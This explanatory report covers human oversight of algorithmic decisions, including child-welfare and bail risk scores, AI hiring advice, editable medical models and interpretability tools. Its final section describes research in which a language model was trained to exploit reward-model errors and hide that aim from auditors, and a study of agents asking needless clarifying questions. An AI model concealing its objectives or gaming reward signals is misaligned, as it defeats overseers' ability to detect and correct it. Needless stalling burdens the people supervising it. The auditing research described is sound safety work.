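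The screeners may have succeeded partly because they paid little attention to the score, since someone who ignored it altogether would also appear to correct every error in it. They did not ignore it altogether. After the tool arrived, the share of reports they sent on stayed at about 45% overall but rose from 58% to 71% among reports that met the criterion for the mandatory label. They may still have paid little attention to scores in the middle of the range. Wildeman and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a similar tool. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores, attended to extreme ones, and rarely changed a decision to match the score. If Allegheny's screeners worked the same way, part of the result in the 11–15 band reflects indifference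 to the score rather than detection of the fault.

Either way, these children were better off than they would have been under automatic screening. The study offers weaker evidence about why, because it is retrospective and the researchers could not vary the screeners' working conditions. They think it mattered that screeners could open the original records, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with a score might do less well.

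The lack of an explanation could have helped or hurt. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if the tool had displayed its inputs, screeners might have spotted the false zeros and discovered the fault, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

### The tool today

The county has since fixed the fault. The tool's second version dates from December 2018 (Allegheny County, 2019). Later versions stopped predicting repeat reports, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool was still in use in autumn 2026.

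The screen has also changed, so the findings from 2016 and 2017 may not apply to the newer design. By 2024, a report with a score of 18 to 20 and a child under 16 in the household appeared as "high-risk protocol", without a number, and the software selected an investigation by default. A score of 1 to 12 with no child under seven produced a "low-risk protocol" and a default of no investigation. Supervisors can override both defaults and, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, regularly do. But the defaults make it easier to agree than to disagree, and a screener who sees only a label cannot tell a borderline 18 from a 20.

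The county's 2024 review of research also summarises interviews that Kawakami and colleagues published in 2022. Screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some improvised a way to find out by rerunning the tool with slightly altered data, which is the kind of exploration overseers need. Some felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing with it required.

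Evidence on fairness is mixed. The county cites an analysis by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which found that screeners had sent on the highest-risk reports about Black and white children at different rates, and that this gap fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied an earlier period and found only slight changes. Critics have focused on disability. HRDAG (2023), a human rights data group that examined the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reports that the ACLU and the US Department of Justice feared it was "forever flagging" disabled parents. In 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple who say the county took their child because of their disabilities. NCCPR (2026), a campaign group critical of child-welfare agencies, expects the tool to feature in the case, although the defendants are all people. An Associated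 Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center found that families may not know their scores, which makes it hard for them to raise such objections.

### Predicting who will break the terms of bail

Many American courts use risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Yiling Chen and Green, who later argued against relying on human oversight of government algorithms, tested how well people use such scores. They built a model from the records of defendants whom courts had released, so they knew who had later missed court or been arrested again. The model used age, type of offence, earlier failures to appear, and the number of past arrests and convictions.

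The researchers recruited 554 online workers, who each read 25 short profiles and estimated the chance that the defendant would break the terms of release. Everyone saw the model's five inputs plus the defendant's race and gender. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's estimate. The researchers scored each answer as one minus its Brier score (the squared gap between prediction and outcome), so higher is better. They also counted false positives, meaning defendants who kept to the terms despite a predicted risk above the 50% threshold.

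People without the model's estimate averaged 0.756, people with it 0.786, and the model alone 0.807. The false positive rates were 17.7%, 14.8% and 10.1%, respectively. Seeing the estimate improved people's predictions, but on balance their revisions made the estimate worse. They also could not tell when to revise it. Participants who expressed more confidence performed worse, and their ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases. That is a small sample for judging a model, but a judge or caseworker who is new to a tool faces the same problem.

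To measure how far the model's estimate moved people, Green and Chen compared the average predictions for each defendant. Let c be the average without the estimate, t the average with it, and r the estimate itself. Its influence is

I = (t − c)/(r − c).

If people would predict 30% unaided, the model gives 50%, and people who see that figure predict 42%, the model's influence is 0.6, because the prediction moved 12 of the 20 points toward the model's estimate. The measured average was 0.61. When the model's estimate was lower than people's own, its influence was about the same for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also gave a higher figure than the model in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants.

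Some of this may come from double counting, because participants reacted strongly to past convictions, which the model had already taken into account and which were more common among the Black defendants. Once the researchers controlled for such characteristics, race was not significantly linked to how people departed from the model's estimate, though it was still linked to how much the estimate raised their predictions. The effect on the final numbers was modest. When the model's estimate was higher than people's own, seeing it raised the average prediction by 7.7 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.4 for white ones. The corresponding difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared averages for each defendant instead of individual predictions. Access to the model improved accuracy by a similar proportion for both groups. The experiment shows that people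 can add a disparity to a model's advice, but not that courts do so to the same extent.

Judges have more experience than online workers and more at stake. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) caution in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* that design choices strongly affect the results of such crowd experiments, so it is difficult to generalise from them. But judges' expertise might not help. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges believed a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could, so judges might override good estimates more often.

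### Hiring and lending with a fair and a discriminatory AI

A recruiter who reviews a biased recommendation may share the bias. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study hiring, note that few researchers have compared the fairness of people, AI, and people helped by AI. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre made this comparison with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025).

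The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up numbers, as a stand-in for job performance. They also received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. They were shown each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

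460 professionals decided without AI advice. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, so those users could see when the AI graded an applicant lower for being a woman or an Italian.

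The professionals made little use of either system. Even when the AI preferred one applicant as strongly as it could, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. The average results of their choices show what this cost them:

| Who chose the applicants | Lending: units repaid | Hiring: sums solved |
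|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Professionals with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| The fair AI's recommendations alone | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| The generic AI's recommendations alone | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than picking at random. The AI's advantage may be exaggerated, because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants and did not keep a separate test set.

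The generic AI still affected who got the job or the loan. Working alone, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans over otherwise similar applicants. The fair AI removed the preference for women, but German professionals still favoured German applicants. The generic AI made Italians less likely to succeed, and male professionals who would have tended to favour women favoured men instead. The professionals therefore ignored most of the useful advice but were still influenced by some of the discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, attributes the results to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, since people departed from the advice in ways that suited their own preferences.

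EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for employers who reward results and leave fairness up to the reviewer. The professionals earned nothing for being fair and would have earned the most by following the generic AI. These incentives may be realistic. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, Gaudeul and colleagues found that people put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Employers might get better results if they gave such guidance and rewarded people for following it, but the experiment did not test this.

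### The same wrong mark under two labels

Experiments like these change what the AI recommends, so they can't isolate the effect of knowing that a recommendation came from a machine. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, kept the recommendation the same and changed its stated source. They asked 1,339 working teachers in Greece to review a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark. They told a random half of the teachers that an AI had given the mark and the other half that a person had. Separately, they varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

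Silicon Canals, a technology news site, describes a harsh version in which work worth eight points had been given five, and the teacher could see everything needed to find the error. The researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's revised mark and the mark the work deserved. With harsh marks, the gap was 22% larger when the mark was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. At that rate, if teachers left a student one point short under the colleague label, they would leave the student about 1.2 points short under the AI label. With lenient marks, the label made no statistically significant difference.

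This is unusually direct evidence of automation bias, because the work and the error were identical and only the supposed source differed. It also shows that an attitude survey is a poor substitute for a test, since teachers said they distrusted AI and still accepted its harsh mistakes (Dolan, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, 2026). However, the 22% is a relative difference, so it does not show what share of wrong marks a school's teachers would correct. The exercise was also invented, so there was no student who might complain.

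### What a reviewer needs to correct a recommendation

Allegheny's screeners had information that the model lacked. They knew what the caller had said, and they could look up the family history that the faulty queries had turned into zeros. The bail experiment gave people only the model's inputs plus race and gender. In the hiring and lending experiment, users of the generic AI saw exactly the information it used, and users of the fair AI also saw gender and nationality. These participants could improve on the model only by weighing the same facts better or by using characteristics that the designers had deliberately left out. Unsurprisingly, they did neither well. The experiments give reason for concern about reviewers who have roughly the same information as the model, but they provide little evidence about recruiters who interview the candidate themselves.

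The teachers show that having the information is not enough. They had the student's work in front of them, and many years of marking would not have made the arithmetic easier. A reviewer also has to form a view of the work before being influenced by the computer's answer. Screeners in Allegheny had spent years doing this because they had no score to rely on. The human resources staff and bankers were experienced too, but not at guessing how many sums a stranger could solve, so their experience gave them confidence without much relevant skill.

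Feedback could help reviewers improve with experience. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. Feedback is also limited in call screening, because the county learns much less about a family it does not investigate. It is reasonable to guess that feedback would help, but none of these studies compared reviewers who received it with reviewers who did not.

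Even a skilled reviewer with good information can correct only the errors that a single case reveals. A reviewer can see that a file lacks a family history, but not that the system tends to score disabled parents too high, because each high score may look reasonable beside the records that produced it. Even in the hiring experiment, where the generic AI's grades for gender and nationality were on the screen every time, no single choice of a German over an Italian proved that anyone had discriminated. The researchers found the bias by comparing thousands of choices. To find such bias in its own decisions, an agency or employer would have to count what its reviewers accept and reject for each group.

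## A pneumonia risk model that doctors could inspect and correct

People who can read a model may easily spot a mistake that no single case would reveal. In the 1990s, researchers trying to predict which pneumonia patients would die found that one of their models had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors who relied on it could have sent some of their most vulnerable patients home. Researchers have since built models and tools that let doctors find and correct such errors, but experiments on whether people notice more mistakes when they can see how a model works have had discouraging results.

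### What the model learned about asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project that compared ways of estimating a pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing would score 0.5.

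Another method in the comparison produced readable if-then rules. One was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was real in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the project's purpose was to predict risk before anyone decided on treatment. A hospital that used the rule to choose whom to admit would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their risk.

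The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. They knew how to repair that error, such as by retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients, despite its lower accuracy. It had made the same error about asthma, but they could correct it by setting a single number to zero or changing it from negative to positive.

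### Reading and editing an additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a generalised additive model, which is almost as easy to read as logistic regression but can follow more complicated patterns. The data covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died, and described each by 46 inputs such as age, temperature and blood tests. If p is the probability of death, the model has the form

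log(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆).

The left side is the log-odds of death, β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve showing one input's contribution. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Caruana and colleagues also added ten terms that each depend on two inputs, such as age and cancer, and displayed these as heat maps. On this dataset, at least, making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. The full model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are much harder to read.

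To read a curve, a doctor finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the log-odds on the vertical axis. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, reaches zero at about 70 and climbs to +0.35 at 86. A small jump at 67 might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. Another at 86 might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be an accident of the data. The curve falls above age 100, probably because there were so few patients that old. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which applies additive models to genetic sequences, recommends finding the places where a curve changes and checking how many examples support each change.

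Curves can also expose odd record-keeping. The heart-rate curve had a strange shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, and nobody had a rate between 40 and 120. Staff apparently entered zero whenever the rate was normal or unmeasured.

A doctor can repair the asthma error by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma adds to the risk. Suppose that the learned term subtracts 0.3 from the log-odds of a patient with asthma, and that the doctor considers changing it to zero or to +0.3. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. For an 86-year-old (+0.35) with a very high fever (+1.0) and no other unusual readings, the other terms add up to −0.85. The predictions for that patient, and for one whose other readings are all average, would be:

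| Contribution of asthma | 86-year-old with high fever | Patient with average readings |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (as learned) | 24% | 8% |
| 0 (term deleted) | 30% | 10% |
| +0.3 (term redrawn) | 37% | 13% |

The edit changes the odds by the same factor for everyone with asthma, but it changes the predicted risk most for patients whose risk is near 50%. Because each curve averages zero across the training patients, deleting one does not bias the predictions overall, although redrawing one can raise or lower their average.

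A doctor cannot use an ordinary accuracy test to check whether the edit was right. The asthmatic patients in the test data received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so the learned curve fits their outcomes better than the corrected one. Doctors have to use medical knowledge to decide whether to correct a curve and by how much. Some surprising curves are correct, so a doctor who deleted all of them would sometimes delete a real discovery. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted someone to investigate before changing the terms.

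Retraining can also undo a repair. If someone removes asthma from the inputs and retrains the model, related inputs such as wheezing may take over part of asthma's effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing correlated inputs changes the model's curves, and that the curves don't show cause and effect.

Caruana (2017) later said in a talk that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it. The pneumonia case shows that an additive model makes a known error visible and easy to change. It is weaker evidence that doctors would find an unknown error, because the researchers already knew about the asthma problem when they drew the curve. Larger models also take more work to inspect. Caruana and colleagues built a second model for hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms. They showed the six terms that contributed most to the risk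 of each of three patients, and did not try to examine the whole model.

Even a small model can be hard to check. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that standard methods often learn two-input terms that are too irregular to compare with expert knowledge, and proposes restricting each term to a simple hill shape. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can have visibly different curves. A doctor who approves one set of curves has therefore checked that model but may have learned less about the disease than it seems.

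### Tools for exploring, editing and advising

Static curves do not let a doctor ask what would happen to a different patient. For *Gamut*, Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) interviewed nine machine-learning specialists about what people need to ask about a model. The specialists wanted to know which inputs produced a prediction, why several cases received different predictions, and what would change if an input changed. They also wanted to find similar cases, see where the model was uncertain, and rank the inputs by importance. The resulting tool, also named Gamut, links an additive model's curves to a breakdown of individual predictions and a table of cases. Twelve professional data scientists tried it, and some asked to use it in their own work.

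Gamut only lets users view a model, and *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) added editing. In the paper's example, doctors think that the risk of death should rise gradually between ages 81 and 87, so they select that part of the curve and smooth it. One panel shows the model's updated accuracy, another describes the patients whose predictions will change, and a third records each edit with the doctor's reasons and lets anyone reverse it. The asthma edit would probably lower the model's measured accuracy, so anyone reviewing it later would need the recorded reason.

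*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a follow-up paper on the same editor, says the tool is meant to align models with people's values as well as their knowledge. A hospital then has to decide whose values count and who may edit the model. Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) and found that interpreting a model is often a negotiation between the people who build, test and use it.

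People can also give advice to neural networks, which have no curves to redraw. Lee, Lo and colleagues (2020) introduced a method for this, called LIMEADE, in *Explanation-Based Tuning of Opaque Machine Learners with Application to Paper Recommendation*. LIMEADE first fits a simple, readable model that imitates the network. It shows the user the features that mattered most to a prediction, and the user marks one as a good or bad sign. The software then finds or creates examples that contain the feature, labels them according to the advice, and gives more weight to those that resemble the original case. Finally, it retrains the network with these examples added.

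Lee and colleagues used LIMEADE in a website that recommends computer science papers. When a user gives a term a thumbs-up, the software takes the 100 papers in which that term is most prominent, averages their numerical representations into one artificial paper, and adds it to the user's list of liked papers. In a study with 21 participants, LIMEADE improved people's sense of control, trust and satisfaction. These results reflect how people felt about using the tool and don't establish that users' advice corrected any errors.

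For the pneumonia network, the same approach would mean adding invented asthmatic patients labelled as deaths. The 1990s researchers knew of a similar repair, relabelling the real asthmatic patients as deaths, but it would have confused needing care with dying. When a doctor edits an additive model, the change is exactly what the doctor draws. Retraining a network can also change predictions the advice didn't cover, so someone has to test the network afterward to find out what the advice did.

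Concept bottleneck models are neural networks with an intermediate stage that people can read. In a model for chest X-rays, the first stage estimates named concepts, such as fluid around the lung or a collapsed lobe, and the second stage calculates the risk from those estimates alone. If a doctor sees that there is no fluid, they can overwrite that estimate, and the second stage recalculates the risk. This works only for concepts that the designers included and that the doctor can judge better than the model. It also corrects only one patient's prediction at a time. If the second stage had wrongly learned that asthma lowers the risk, the error would remain until someone edited that stage. Language models are harder to inspect and correct because their internal features do not come with names.

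### Checking predicted risks against outcomes

A model whose curves all look sensible can still predict the wrong risks. A doctor who wants to know whether about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% actually have the outcome needs to check the model's confidence calibration, usually with a reliability diagram. To draw one, an analyst sorts past patients into bins by predicted risk, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots each bin as a point. The horizontal axis shows the average predicted risk in the bin, and the vertical axis shows the share of its patients who had the outcome. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie along the diagonal.

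Suppose the model gave 200 patients a 30% risk of death, and 90 of them died. The observed rate is 45%, so the point lies 15 percentage points above the diagonal, and the model has underestimated their risk. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the true risk were 30%, about 60 of the 200 would die, and the number would usually fall between 47 and 73.

Recalibration converts the model's scores into probabilities that match the observed rates. The simplest method is a lookup table that replaces 30% with 45%. In an additive model, the analyst could instead raise the baseline. The log-odds are −0.85 at 30% and −0.20 at 45%, so adding 0.65 to β₀ corrects the predictions for this group. The same change would raise a prediction of 10% to about 17%, which is an improvement only if the model underestimated those patients' risk in the same way. If it did not, the analyst can fit a conversion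 curve that corrects low and high scores by different amounts. Either way, the analyst should test the corrected scores on patients whose data did not contribute to the correction.

Adding to the baseline keeps the patients in the same order of risk, so the AUC does not change, but decisions may change a great deal. If the hospital admits patients whose predicted risk is above 40%, it would have sent these 200 home before recalibration and would admit them after it.

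An average can also hide differences between groups. If 100 of the 200 patients were under 65, and 30 of them died compared with 60 of the 100 older patients, the original prediction of 30% would have been right for the younger group and far too low for the older one. Recalibrating everyone to 45% would correct the overall rate but give both groups the wrong risk. Errors in opposite directions are even harder to notice. If 15 younger and 45 older patients had died, the combined rate would have been exactly 30%, and the point would have been on the diagonal.

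Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrate*, present a tool that lets an analyst find such differences by selecting a range of any input, such as age, and drawing a separate diagram for those cases. The choice of bins can also change the result. In one of their examples, a model appears well calibrated when every bin holds the same number of cases, but not when every bin covers the same range of probabilities. Diagrams for small subgroups are also less reliable, because a few deaths can move a point a long way.

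A reliability diagram would not have exposed the asthma error, even one drawn for asthmatic patients alone. Those patients died less often, so the model's low risk predictions matched the records. Using those predictions to decide who should receive care would have been dangerous, and recognising that danger took someone who could read the model and knew how hospitals treated asthma.

### Whether seeing inside a model helps people catch mistakes

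Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the idea in four experiments with 3,800 online participants. Participants used a model to help them estimate New York apartment prices. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. Most of the experiments also varied whether the model used two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all of them, so any differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

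People who saw the two-input model's formula were better at guessing its predictions, but no better at following them when that would have helped. The researchers also showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it added $350,000 per bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula, including the $350,000 figure, corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

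In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned there was a model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth it returned, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the formula had probably overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment. They suggest asking for a person's own estimate first, flagging unusual cases, and hiding the formula until somebody requests it. The researchers knew in advance which apartments were unusual, but a hospital would need software to detect unusual patients, and the software could miss some.

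The participants were laypeople using a simple pricing formula, so doctors might do better with medical curves. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula and seeing where it would go wrong, and they note that this would have been much harder with an opaque model. Being able to read a model may therefore help someone who searches it for weaknesses before use, as it did in the asthma case, even if it hinders someone who has to judge one case after another.

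Specialists who look for problems in a model can still miss many of them. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and built six common problems into the exercise. For one, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which produced a spike in the age curve. Six participants had an additive model, and five used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among a model's inputs. Every participant answered questions aimed at each problem, but on average they noticed only 2.5 of the six. Four of the 11 questioned the spike at 38. One of the others said they didn't know the reason for it but decided that it "makes sense". Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

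Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Fewer than 2% could accurately explain what the vertical axis of an input's chart meant, and nearly half did not understand it at all. Participants read the additive models' charts more accurately than SHAP's and found them less taxing. The researchers swapped the labels on some participants' charts so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were about as willing to deploy it as those who saw the correct charts. The survey tested data scientists on census data. A doctor who knows pneumonia might question an implausible curve more readily but have more trouble understanding its scale.

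Developers of such tools seldom measure whether people use them to make models better. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, reviewed 52 papers on visual tools for understanding or improving machine-learning models. Most aimed at concrete improvements, but only 19 described or quantified the effect of a change someone made, and only 15 had an expert act on what the tool showed. Many developers also relied on a small group of experts for both design and testing, and on standard datasets that specialists already know well.

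More recent evidence is partly encouraging but limited. In *VIME* (2024), Das Antar, Molaei and colleagues asked 14 machine-learning experts to examine models that make a series of predictions over time. The experts found it easier to identify wrong decisions with the new tool than with an adapted version of Google's What-If Tool, and 12 of them chose the new tool when they could explore freely. One error they could find was a driving model's prediction that a car could brake from over 50 mph to a stop within one intersection. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested whether 25 people could work out an input's contribution and predict the effect of changing it. Those tasks measure how well people read a correct model, which is a different skill from noticing a faulty one. The two may be related, since people in Kaur and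 colleagues' survey who read the charts more accurately were also less willing to deploy the model.

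## Inspecting and adjusting a language model from the inside

A language model computes each word from billions of numbers, none of which is labeled with a concept such as "asthma". Researchers have still found ways to identify meaningful patterns among these numbers and to change a model's behavior by altering them. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether investigators could use such methods to find an aim that its researchers had trained a model to conceal.

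### The hidden-objective audit

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One group trained the model. Four other teams looked for worrying behaviour and its cause, without knowing the model's aim or how the model had acquired it.

The aim concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give answers people like. Reward models make mistakes. The trainers fed the language model invented documents describing 52 supposed mistakes, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that this later training had never rewarded. The model had therefore picked up a general tendency to do whatever it had learned that reward models favour, rather than a list of separate habits. The trainers also taught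 it not to reveal this tendency when asked.

Three teams could question the model, search its training data and study its internal workings. The fourth could only talk to it, as a customer would. In the three days they had, the first three teams found the aim and the fourth did not.

The successful teams combined several methods. They searched the training data for suspicious topics, which could lead them to the invented documents. They questioned the model in unusual ways, because training a model to keep quiet in its normal role may not cover every other role. They also checked which internal features were active when the model behaved oddly. A feature that responds to text about reward models is a strong clue.

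The contribution of the internal features is hard to isolate because every team that could read them could also search the training data. With only four teams, luck and skill could also have affected the result. The result does suggest that access matters, which is a problem for outside auditors who can only converse with a model. Marks and colleagues also tried eight techniques after the aim was known. Those tests show how a technique can find the aim, but they give little evidence of how often it would succeed for someone who didn't know what to look for.

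*AuditBench* (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale, with 56 models, 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, in place of the human teams. Some of the investigator's tools read or changed the target model's internals. Others only changed how it questioned the model, for example by writing the opening words of the answer and letting the model continue. The most successful tools were of this second kind and used a helper model to generate many different prompts at once. So reading a model's internals is not always more effective than questioning it, although a better investigator might have used the internal tools more effectively.

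In both exercises, researchers planted the behaviours with narrow extra training, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that the results can depend heavily on how they did it. It is also unclear whether a tool that finds a planted behaviour would find one that arose by itself.

### What a feature is and how a sparse autoencoder finds it

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation and written h. In Google's smallest Gemma 2 model, the list has 2,304 numbers.

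A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses each one for many purposes. Concepts seem to correspond better to directions, which are particular combinations of the numbers. An internal feature is one of these directions, and its strength on a token is how far h extends along it.

A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate neural network that searches for these directions. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model, record the activations, and train the autoencoder to take each one apart and rebuild it:

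f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The top line computes a strength for each of many possible features, with ReLU turning negative values into zero. The bottom line rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are numbers that the autoencoder learns by making the following quantity as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

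The squared difference penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises using many features at once. Training therefore pushes the autoencoder to represent each activation with a few features out of thousands, which tends to produce features that each respond to something recognisable. With a larger λ, the autoencoder uses fewer features but reconstructs the activation less accurately.

Features don't come with names, so researchers collect the passages on which a feature is strongest, and a person or another AI model writes a label that fits them. The label is a guess that someone has to test. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's work on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, lists labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The guilt label describes the passages that activate the feature and does not establish that the model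 feels guilty.

### Steering and prompting

One way to test the guess is to strengthen the feature and see what happens. Steering adds a scaled direction to the activation while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α sets how far h moves along it. If v has length one, the feature's strength rises by α, and a negative α lowers it. The model then uses h′ instead of h in all later computation. Steering therefore adjusts the model's behaviour without changing its weights, and an engineer can reverse it by setting α back to zero.

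A small α often has no visible effect, because the same next word may still score highest. As α increases, the behaviour appears or disappears. If α increases further, the activation moves outside the range that occurred in training, and the text becomes repetitive and then incoherent. The useful range of α differs between models and directions, so engineers have to find it by trial and error.

A person who wants a model to behave differently can also tell it to in a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with steering by having Gemma models work a given concept into their answers. The scores reflected whether the concept appeared, whether the answer followed the user's instruction, and whether it read fluently. Plain prompting beat every steering method, and steering with features from sparse autoencoders was not competitive. A study from October 2026 found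 the opposite for a much narrower problem.

### Treating an overseer's interventions as labels

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied agents that ask needless questions. For example, a user says "ship the draft addressed to Sam", and the agent asks which draft, even though only one is addressed to Sam. Answering one such question takes little effort, but someone who supervises many agents could spend the day on them. Four of the five models asked a question after 84–90% of clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, after 36%.

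Supervisors usually correct an agent and do nothing more with the correction. Zavattari and colleagues proposed using each correction as a label for a moment when something inside the model went wrong. The labels in their study, however, came from a fixed rule rather than from people. The rule used the right answer to mark the episodes in which a supervisor would have stepped in, and two people then checked samples of its labels.

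The researchers recorded the activation just before each reply, found the direction that best separated episodes in which the model asked from those in which it acted, and pushed the activation along that direction. Suppose the activation's strength along this direction averages 10 when the model asks and 4 when it acts. For an episode at 9, a mild push lowers the strength to 4, so α, the amount added, is −5. The stronger push lowers it by a further 6, the gap between the two averages, to −2, so α is −11.

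The stronger push turned most needless questions into actions in all five models. Pushes in random directions changed at most one decision in 74. The researchers tried those only with the mild recipe, so they are fairly compared only with the mild results. The table also shows the results of an attempt to make the change permanent by training a small set of extra weights.

| Model | Questions turned into actions: mild push | Strong push | Permanent edit to the located layers | Permanent edit to all layers |
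|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20% | 97% | Passed 3 of 3 runs | Failed 3 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 12% | 83% | Failed its only run | Passed its only run |
| OLMo-3-7B | 20% | 72% | Failed 3 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 16% | 95% | Failed 3 of 3 | Passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 100% | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |

For everyday use, the researchers wanted to remove the model's needless questions without removing useful ones. They therefore steered the model only when one readout of its activations indicated that the request was clear and another indicated that the model was about to ask a question anyway. In three runs on Qwen, each with 200 new requests, total failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16.

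An independent annotator then judged 60 shuffled episodes without knowing which ones involved steering. By the annotator's count, steering reduced the interventions needed by 81%, compared with 87% by the automatic overseer's count on the same sample. Zavattari and colleagues disclose that the annotator had corrected three mistyped verdicts. The 81% is the better figure to quote because it is based on human judgment, but the sample was small and the task was artificial.

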